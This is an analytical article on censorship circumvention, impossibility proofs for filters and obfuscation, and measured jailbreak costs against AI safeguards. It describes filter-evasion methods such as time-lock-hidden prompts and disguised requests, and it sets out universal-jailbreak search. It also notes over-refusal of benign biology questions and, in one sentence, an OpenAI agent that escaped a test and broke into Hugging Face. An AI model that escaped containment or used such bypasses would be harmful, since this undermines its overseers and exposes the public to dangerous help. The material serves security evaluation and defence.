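| 2022 | About 3% of internet users | Batke and Edelson |

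Much of the apparent nine-tenths fall in VPN use in the last two rows could come from differences in method rather than from the crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017. The two estimates for 2015 already differ sixfold.

The Geedge leak provides better evidence. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analysed Geedge's weekly reports on two mobile and broadband companies in Xinjiang from January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of all traffic crossing the region's borders and never reached 6%. The five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the top five foreign apps that Geedge tracked, and carried 1,000 times as much data. The paper concludes from this that VPN use in China is probably a few percent.

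Xinjiang is the most heavily policed region in China, and people there have gone to jail for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson accept that VPN use elsewhere could be two or three times as high, but they think it would still be below 10%. Traffic can also understate the number of users. If a fifth of the population used a VPN for a fifth of their browsing, VPNs would carry just 4% of the traffic. Usage that high seems unlikely, because ordinary foreign services account for some of the 4% in the data, but the data do not rule it out. The best estimate is a low single-digit share, though the true figure could be well above that.

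DataReportal's *Digital 2025* counts 1.11 billion internet users in China, so even 3% of them would be about 33 million people.

Many people in China who circumvent censorship now buy access from an underground market. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 3,431 active sellers of proxy subscriptions, which people in China call airports. Of the 1,667 circumvention users surveyed, 55% used an airport. The respondents came from online communities devoted to circumvention, so they were probably more skilled than the average user. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month.

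The paid proxy services known in China as "airports" typically receive a customer's traffic at a server inside the country and carry it abroad, reportedly over leased business lines that avoid the firewall's congestion. Many are fast enough for video. Well-known international tools do much worse. Habib and colleagues tested eight of them from Beijing in August 2025, and only Lantern, Mullvad and NthLink worked. Lantern's monthly users in China had already fallen from more than 4 million at the start of 2023 to under half a million at the start of 2025.

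Getting past China's firewall is cheap. The bigger obstacles are finding a seller and trusting them. Seventeen respondents complained that they had to get past the firewall before they could buy a tool for doing so. Sellers often vanish, so some customers pay for several subscriptions at once. Most customers pay through Alipay or WeChat, which the state can monitor. Popular tools are also at greater risk because they attract the censor's attention.

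Customers of "airports", as commercial proxy services are known in China, may still face censorship. Of 15 airports that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked websites connected with Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and nine blocked overseas news. Some of the attackers are therefore doing some of the defender's censoring, perhaps because the operators share some of the government's views or hope that it will leave them alone.

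### Russia spends more

Russia began large-scale filtering late, when many of its citizens were already used to foreign services. According to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), a 2017 law required VPN companies to block banned sites for their Russian users or be blocked themselves. After Russia failed to block Telegram, a 2019 law required every telecoms operator to install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials TSPU, that Roskomnadzor controls centrally.

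The new equipment did not prevent mistakes. When Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter in March 2021, its rule matched any address containing "t.co", the name of Twitter's link-shortening service, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. But with central control, Russia could introduce and correct a rule across the country without relying on hundreds of separate companies, which it could not do in 2018.

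Russia has since blocked Facebook, Instagram and many independent news sites, and demand for VPNs has grown in response. In 2025, about a third of Russians surveyed by the independent pollster Levada said they used one at least occasionally. That is roughly ten times the best estimate for China, although the Russian figure comes from a survey and the Chinese one mostly from traffic data.

Russia's pressure on VPNs rose sharply in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *The largest in history* reported that Russia had blocked more than 20 popular services. After the parliamentary elections in September, ten services reported tighter restrictions in a single week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). One service said it had replaced eight servers in five days, and at least two said that Roskomnadzor had blocked all their foreign locations (InternetUA's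 *Роскомнагляд посилив зачистку VPN-сервісів після виборів до Держдуми РФ* (2026)). In December, Antipov's *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (2026) used an analysis of 1.3 million messages to support VPN administrators' accounts of faster blocking. Its headline figure was 19 IP addresses in one minute.

Russia has also become more willing to block unrelated traffic. A VPN operator who loses one address can usually move to a neighbouring one at the same hosting company. Since August, according to *Why VPNs in Russia now go down by whole hosting subnets* (2026), Russia has increasingly blocked entire ranges, most commonly of 256 addresses. This prevents operators from escaping a block by moving to a neighbouring address, but it also cuts off any shop, game or business that rents a server in the same range.

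VPNs have kept working for many people in Russia despite the government's efforts to block them, and its own plans imply as much. Meduza reports that the state has set aside a record sum of nearly 60 billion rubles to filter traffic over three years. In late October, Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* reported that officials were considering a limit on how much foreign data each person could use. An earlier proposal would have charged mobile customers extra above 15 gigabytes a month, reportedly 150 rubles per gigabyte. Someone who used 50 gigabytes through a VPN in a month would have paid an extra 5,250 rubles.

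A cap on foreign data would limit VPN use without the censor having to recognise VPNs, since nearly all of a VPN user's traffic passes through a foreign server. VPN providers could avoid the cap by renting servers in Russia, but a law passed in June 2026 bans Russian hosting companies from serving them. The cap would also affect people who don't use VPNs, because many Russian websites load images, fonts or videos from abroad.

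Money alone may not settle this contest, because many people pay for circumvention tools. Suppose 40 million Russians use VPNs and a quarter of them pay 200 rubles a month. Those paying users would spend 24 billion rubles a year, more than the 20 billion a year that the state has budgeted for filtering. But the government can also make laws and tolerate damage to other people's businesses. It has used that advantage more and more since 2025, when Russian regions began frequently shutting off mobile internet, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones. During some of these shutdowns, phones can reach only approved Russian sites.

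### Iran switches off the connection

A censor with an approved list blocks everything it has not specifically allowed, rather than trying to recognise forbidden traffic. Disguising traffic in a new way or switching to a new server address is therefore no longer enough to get past it. Iran has used this approach on a national scale.

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran cut almost all international internet traffic for about a week. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at around 5% of normal. Banks and many domestic services kept running because Iran had spent years building a national network that can operate without international connections. The government imposed further near-total shutdowns in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and in January 2026, during nationwide protests.

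VPNs were useless to most people during these shutdowns, because a VPN needs some connection to the outside world. The main way around the shutdowns was satellite internet. People had smuggled in tens of thousands of Starlink terminals, but a terminal costs far more than a VPN subscription, users risk prison, and the authorities reportedly jammed the signals in January 2026. A bypass still existed, but it reached only a tiny part of the population.

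A shutdown can also succeed without lasting long. If the government mainly wants to stop protesters from organising and sending out videos during the most dangerous week, a shutdown that holds for that week achieves most of what it wants. However, estimates of the economic loss have run to tens of millions of dollars a day.

Iran has not been willing to accept the damage of a permanent shutdown. Between shutdowns it has relied on ordinary filtering, which has been much less successful. Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp had tens of millions of Iranian users before the government blocked them, and the domestic replacements never attracted most of those users. Surveys have suggested that more than half of Iran's internet users rely on VPNs. In December 2024 the government lifted its ban on WhatsApp and Google's app store, which a large part of the population had circumvented for more than two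 years.

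## What mathematical proofs say about perfect filters

People found ways around the protections on DVDs and the 2013 Xbox One, and around the Great Firewall, but no list of failures can show that a perfect safeguard is impossible, because someone might still build one. A mathematical proof could settle the question, and several published proofs seem to. The oldest concerns a problem central to DRM, and the newer ones concern filters for AI models.

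### Hiding a secret inside a program

A program that plays DVDs contains a key for unscrambling the film, so the studio needs to stop the program's owner from finding it. Programmers attempt this with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) asked whether obfuscation could be perfect. By their standard, someone with the obfuscated program should learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn by running it.

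They proved this impossible in general by designing a program that no method can protect. In simplified form, the program contains a long random password and a long random reply. If a user types the password, the program returns the reply. If a user submits another program instead, the original tests whether that program gives the same reply to the password and, if so, prints all its own secrets. Someone who can only run the original, without seeing its code, has practically no chance of guessing the password. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can submit the program to itself. It will pass the test and print its secrets, because obfuscation has to leave its behaviour unchanged.

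The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptography does. It applies even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and has to hide only one bit of information. Barak and colleagues also designed encryption schemes that are secure in normal use but reveal their key to anyone who has a program that encrypts with it.

For DRM, this means that no tool can be guaranteed to protect the secrets in every program, though particular DRM programs might still keep their keys secret. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived" and say that other ways of making programs unintelligible could still be useful for protecting software.

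One such approach is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The 2001 proof does not rule this out, and cryptographers proposed a way to do it in 2013. But when Barak wrote *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (2016), the only working version he knew of turned a circuit of 16 simple logic gates into 31 gigabytes. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in June 2026 that a secure and usable version was still out of reach.

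Even perfect obfuscation would not stop people from copying films, because a film player has to output the film, and obfuscation cannot hide a program's output. Barak gives the example of a program that prints a credit card number when the user enters zero. Anyone who enters zero will get the number, however well the author obfuscates the program.

Imperfect obfuscation can still be worth paying for. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) that most practical obfuscation consists of roadblocks that slow people down until they give up. Denuvo, which launched 13 years after the impossibility proof, sells this kind of delay. The proof did not help the crackers who struggled to keep up with new games between 2020 and 2025.

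### Filters that run faster than the model

Users of a hosted AI model never receive a copy of the program, so its developer has less need to obfuscate it. The question is whether a filter in front of the model can catch every harmful prompt. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines a filter as a program that reads each prompt and accepts or rejects it. The people who train the filter can test the model as much as they like but can't examine its weights. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. It must also run much faster than the model.

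Most real filters are much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter would add cost and delay to every request. Ball and colleagues give the example of Meta's filter Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters.

They prove that, for some models, no filter of this kind can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

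solution = remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*

The sender makes *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and let *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender, who knows the primes, can replace the full exponent, 2^10 or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With a much larger *n* and a billion squarings, the sender would still need only a few thousand multiplications, while the solver would have to do all billion squarings. Extra processors would not help the solver much because each squaring needs the result of the last.

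In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, and the resulting prompt looks like any innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter must either let the harmful prompt through or reject innocent ones as well.

All this assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but this is a stronger assumption than ordinary encryption needs. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) cites an earlier proof that nobody can build such a puzzle from an idealised scrambling function alone. If the sender uses the function *q* times to make the puzzle, a solver with enough processors needs only about *q* rounds to open it, so opening the puzzle takes little longer than making it. A powerful quantum computer could also break the 1996 version by finding the primes, although newer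 versions may resist this.

### How big the speed gap has to be

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, states the gap more exactly. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes a trillion steps, an ε of 0.5 would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million. A filter with 1% of the model's steps would take 10 billion, and the theorem would cover it only if ε were above about 0.83. The result is therefore clearest for very weak filters, and a company cannot use it to determine whether a filter that takes 1% as many steps as its model is too weak.

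The theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. In a lecture, Gluch gave three reasons for setting that case aside. If people trusted such a filter, they could use it instead of the model, and if they didn't, they would have the same safety problem again. Researchers would also have to look inside the model to learn what such a filter can do, because otherwise they couldn't be sure it would block prompts designed to fool it. These reasons are less convincing for a company that mostly trusts its model and can examine it. The company might use a second copy just to judge prompts, and paying for twice the computation could be worthwhile where a single failure would be catastrophic.

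### A model built to be vulnerable

The proof uses an unusual model with a hidden mode in which it looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and obeys the message inside. Marinov and Fitzgerald state explicitly in their notes that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The theorem shows that some models exist for which every sufficiently fast filter can be bypassed, which is much weaker than the existence claim that every safeguard can be bypassed.

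Ball and colleagues answer that an outside filter has to work without anyone knowing what is inside the model, so one bad model defeats a general guarantee. This is a good argument against relying on a filter to make a secretive company's model safe, and they conclude that government auditors should have access to the weights. The argument is weaker when a developer filters its own model, because the developer can examine it.

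The researchers conceded in an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but noted that weaknesses in cryptography often seem contrived until someone exploits them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum. That version also has theorems about filters that run as long as the model or somewhat longer, but in those theorems the model must share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use.

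Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with two real filters and 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. About 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. Disguising the prompts raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. This supports the idea that a weak filter can miss a request that a stronger model would understand. But the filters had only 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about the best-defended commercial systems.

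In a later study, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got disguised requests past the safeguards of several commercial models. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze said in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Real models can therefore be vulnerable to the same general approach even without a hidden mode, although a developer can train a filter to recognise a particular disguise.

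The researchers had asked whether anyone could make language models safe from the outside, without understanding how they work. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the answer was a resounding no. The theorem supports this broad interpretation if "safe" means guaranteed safe and the filter is much weaker than the model. The magazine's headline omits both conditions.

### Filters that check the answer

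A separate theorem covers output filters, which read the model's answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues accept that such a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise, so they consider harm that becomes clear only later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Whether such an answer was harmful depends on what eventually happens, which neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. Ball and colleagues prove that in some such cases no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

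*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this proof lets the attacker rewrite both the model and the definition of harm. The new model hides a message in its answer, and the new definition counts the answer as harmful because of that message, which the filter cannot detect. The paper argues that this breaks a basic requirement of its framework, that a system should behave properly when nobody is attacking it.

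They prove instead that if a model and a filter each do their own part securely, the combination is secure. This doesn't show how to build a secure filter, and they accept that a good one may have to be about as complex as the model. Their objection is convincing for dangers that experts can recognise, such as instructions for making a weapon. It matters less for advice with unpredictable effects, which would be hard to filter even if nobody had hidden anything in it.

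### What NIST's proof shows

In 2026, CybersecAsia reported that NIST "argues robustness is mathematically impossible". In its own announcement, NIST said this only about fixed sets of guardrails, and added that defenders can still make attacks much harder. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, proves less than either statement.

Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns the shortest program able to print a given text. Printing a million random digits, for example, takes a much longer program than printing a million zeros. Suppose a checker could prove, for some harmful prompt, that no program of a million bits or fewer can print it. Someone could write a program that searches through all possible proofs and prints the first prompt proven to have this property. The program might take 1,000 bits, plus 20 more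 to store the number one million. This 1,020-bit program would print a prompt that was proven to require more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove such a statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

This is a limit on proving how complex a prompt is. A filter doesn't need to know a prompt's complexity to recognise a request for bomb-making instructions, and Vassilev does not prove that the filter would miss the request. The broad conclusion is also wrong as stated, because a filter that rejects every prompt is a fixed rule that no prompt can get past. A valid impossibility proof has to account for false positives.

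*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a guardrail deciding which programs an AI agent may run can't both block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one, because no algorithm can always predict what a program will do. But a guardrail can do one or the other. A list of approved programs can keep out all the dangerous ones, if whoever approves them makes no mistakes, but it also keeps out many harmless ones. Game consoles and Iran's internet shutdowns work in much the same way.

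Vassilev recommends continuing to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when a guardrail fails. This advice is sensible, but decades of experience with computer security support it better than the proof does.

### From existence to cost

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such proofs in *Impossibility Results in AI* and concluded that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but that others are too specific or rely on unstated assumptions. We can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how much effort an attack takes. For example, every Blu-ray disc has a key that unlocks it, but guessing the key would take far too long, so attackers took keys from players instead. Barak and colleagues and Ball and colleagues describe attacks that take little effort, but on programs and models they designed to be vulnerable. The proofs don't establish whether finding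 a jailbreak for a real AI model takes an expert ten minutes or ten years.

The proofs also treat defence as a single decision to accept or reject a prompt, but a company that hosts a model can keep records and act later. Anyone willing to spend the computing time can open a time-lock puzzle, so the company could unlock and check stored prompts overnight and ban the accounts that sent harmful ones, though by then the attacker would already have the answers.

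An AI provider could also check a random sample of prompts thoroughly before the model answers. If each check always worked and cost as much as running the model, checking 5% of prompts would add 5% to the computing bill. An attacker would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once after sending 20 disguised prompts, and a 92% chance after sending 50. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their theorem doesn't support that general rule because it compares one filter with one model on one prompt.

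Random checks work best if the company also bans attackers it catches, verifies users' identities to stop those attackers from opening new accounts, and limits how many prompts each account can send. Random checks would seriously hinder someone who needs help at every stage of a long project, but an attacker who needs only one answer would still have a 95% chance of getting it.

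## Jailbreaks of hosted AI models

Companies that host AI models now use several safeguards at once, and an attacker has to get past all of them to receive a harmful answer. Until about 2024, most developers relied mainly on training the model to refuse. Users often posted working jailbreaks online within days of a release, and when a developer blocked one prompt, a reworded version tended to work. The best-defended models have become much harder to break since then, but skilled testers still break them.

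### The layers of a modern defence

Refusal training is the oldest layer of defense. Developers give the model many harmful requests and reward it for declining them. The model develops a strong tendency to refuse, but an unusual prompt can still get a harmful answer. Some developers also train their models to reason about the safety rules before answering, or to give only the safe part of an answer. Asked how to make explosives, such a model might list licensed pyrotechnicians.

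Classifiers form a second layer of defense outside the model. A classifier that checks answers can run while the model is writing and stop the answer partway through.

A third layer monitors the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a separate AI can check these steps for signs of a harmful plan. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, would choose this layer if a developer could have only one. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a summary of an interview with Gleave, even a successful jailbreak rarely stops the model from discussing the harmful task openly in its reasoning. Developers can also use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed.

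In the last layer, the company looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and bans people who keep trying to get past the safeguards. Gleave considers bans weak currently because resellers make it easy to get another account. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. He would require a minimum deposit, which makes replacing accounts expensive without requiring users to prove who they are. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 suspicious prompts, and an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a jailbreak. The attacker would need 50 accounts, so a $50 deposit that the company keeps would add $2,500 to the cost.

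Layers of safeguards help most when they miss different attacks. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If half of the attacks that get past one layer also get past the next, 2.5% do. Gleave warns that probes can cause this problem. They depend on the same internal activity as the model's own refusals, so a prompt that gets past the refusals may also get past the probe.

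A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 showed why a second layer of safeguards is useful. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked several versions of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version rarely refused when its biological classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused throughout the assessment, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the weakness in the model's training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

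### Anthropic's classifiers and their cost

In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, describing which content to allow and forbid. It then used AI to generate many examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model with classifiers.

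The classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and increased the computation required by 23.7%. Volunteers had attacked an earlier prototype for about 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the more practical version of the safeguard. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. This safeguard could therefore also be circumvented, but the other 335 participants failed despite the financial incentive.

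Anthropic has since sharply reduced the extra computation its safeguards need. Its next system, described in January 2026, checks every conversation with a probe that uses little computation and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Suppose the probe adds 0.5% to the computation for an answer, the classifier adds 25%, and 2% of conversations go to the classifier. The average increase is then 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%, compared with 25% if the classifier checked every conversation. Anthropic reported an actual increase of about 1%. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and in about 1,700 hours of testing, experts found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

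Anthropic's second system used a small fraction of the resources that the first did and appears to have been at least as strong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defence must use more resources just to keep up. However, different people tested the two systems under different rules, so the hours of testing don't measure precisely how much stronger the second one was.

### Harmless questions that get blocked

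Even a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 500 mistakes in every million harmless requests. These mistakes fall mostly on people who work in the subjects that the safeguards cover. SecureBio measures such mistakes in biology with BioTIER, a set of 542 biologist-written prompts that range from benign questions to requests for help with the most dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026 and 57% in early November.

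These results are compatible with a very low overall refusal rate. If one harmless request in 1,000 concerns biology close to the forbidden area, and the safeguards block 43% of those, they block only 0.043% of all harmless requests. A company could thus report a very low refusal rate for its typical customer while a virologist finds the model almost useless. People who don't work in laboratories sometimes have this problem too. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship model in mid-2026, how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

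Wide safety margins like these are practical in biology because few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. They are much less practical in computer security. As Gleave points out, writing malicious software that hides deep in an operating system is not very different from writing a legitimate driver, and AI companies earn much of their money from programming. Defenders also need help with attacks. When one of OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model for part of its investigation because the hosted models refused to help.

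### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has measured safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two models' safeguards against biological misuse. The first model's safeguards took about 10 minutes to break because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second model was released six months later, and its safeguards took more than seven hours to break because the tester had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

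Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he said that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model, while one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes on the same model. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

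As of its report on models released by October 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models seemed to lose little competence, since their answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Jailbreaks for harms outside biology had previously taken only minutes on at least one model, so if the results are comparable, strong protection had spread beyond biology.

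Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it can overstate or understate a model's robustness. Testers improve their tools, so a model that took seven hours to jailbreak last year might take less now even if it hasn't changed. The measure also depends heavily on who is attacking. The public needed about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's challenge, while a specialist may need only a working day for a comparable system.

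At $200 an hour, seven hours of the expert's time would cost about $1,400, compared with about $33 for 10 minutes. A criminal group could easily afford either. The main obstacle is finding someone with the necessary skill who is willing to help. That obstacle grew more than the cost did, because the first model needed only a known trick, while the second needed original research.

### Investment matters more than capability

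The institute found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak just by getting smarter. Some researchers had expected them to, because smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in these scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

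The comparison within one model is even more persuasive, because the model's general intelligence can't explain why it takes five hours to break for biology and 10 minutes for other harms. Companies had concentrated their extra classifiers and training on biology. Gleave adds that biology was an easier place to start, because experts can draw a fairly clear line around the most dangerous topics. For chemical weapons, international treaties already name the agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry.

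### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) measured the cost of attack in dollars instead of hours. The researchers tested the leading models of four companies on five types of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidates. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

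Running every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in stages. They first tried each candidate on eight harmful requests in each area. Candidates that succeeded on at least half of the requests in an area moved on to 24 more, and then to the full set of 72. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75% of the full set. Automated graders checked that each answer was relevant and contained specific, harmful information, since a model can appear to cooperate while providing nothing useful.

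| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's candidate jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and none worked on Fable 5, whose safeguards had come into question in June after a report from Amazon.

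The average cost is simply the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search on Grok 4.5 therefore cost about 63 × $58, or $3,650. But an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues estimated that attacker's cost separately:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success

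This calculation assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on a few requests and thoroughly tests only the promising ones. It also counts near-identical jailbreaks as one, because they exploit the same weakness. On this measure, a jailbreak for one area other than biology cost $102–206 on Grok 4.5 and $307–581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing every candidate thoroughly would have cost up to $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini. The widely quoted figure of "under $300" for both models therefore depends on using the simpler average, although all these sums are small.

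### Why $14,000 is a lower bound

The $14,000 figure for breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's tests is a calculated lower bound, not an amount anyone paid. It comes from a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. An attacker drawing more of them at random would therefore need at least about 333 tries on average. Multiplying that by the cost of testing each candidate gives about $14,200.

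The same calculation would give roughly $142,000 if 10,000 random candidates had failed. The bound therefore depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tried as well as on the strength of the safeguards. The true cost of that kind of search could be much higher than $14,200, or infinite if none of the possible combinations works.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which could be cheaper and can work better against strong defences. They also tested only direct conversations, not models working as agents with access to other software. They therefore call their test a minimum standard. A model that fails it has weaknesses that competitors already know how to prevent, but a skilled attacker may still be able to break one that passes. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to break the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

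FAR.AI's test found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert guidance had produced ten such jailbreaks on the slightly older Grok 4.3, so its developer had apparently strengthened the biology safeguards while leaving those in other areas as weak as before. Because no biology jailbreak was found on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is wrong to say that a $58 attack on that model extracted harmful information in every area tested.

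The biology result is less certain than the others. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the automated graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on all 72 requests would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the same method found the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but some universal biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

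### Results from late 2026

The companies have since replaced several of the models in FAR.AI's comparison. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, covers newer ones, with results up to the start of December 2026. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The last two columns of the table show what these rates would imply for someone who made 50 attempts, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

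| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

The figures for 50 attempts are probably too high, because a model that blocks one attempt is likely to block similar ones, and the company may ban the account before the fiftieth. One success is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak to someone who needs help with a long project. Still, the table shows that even a low failure rate gives limited protection against a persistent attacker unless the company detects repeated attempts.

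The safeguards on these three models are slightly weaker for biology than for chemistry, whereas FAR.AI found the opposite on Grok and Gemini in July. The two organisations measure different things, so the difference may come from the choice of requests or attacks.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which it hides the models' names, and has paid participants more than $1 million. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a difference of about 38 times.

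### The least protected model

Because an attacker can choose among models, the weakest one that is capable enough sets the price of forbidden help:

cost to the attacker = lowest cost among all sufficiently capable models

If the four models FAR.AI tested were the only ones available, an attacker who wanted help in an area where Grok 4.5's safeguards were weak would pay about $58. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that. Bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise the attacker's cost to $278, and bringing both up to the level of the other two would raise it to more than $14,000. So once a few companies have strong safeguards, further spending does more good at the companies that lag behind. FAR.AI says those companies could close much of the gap with methods their competitors have already described publicly.

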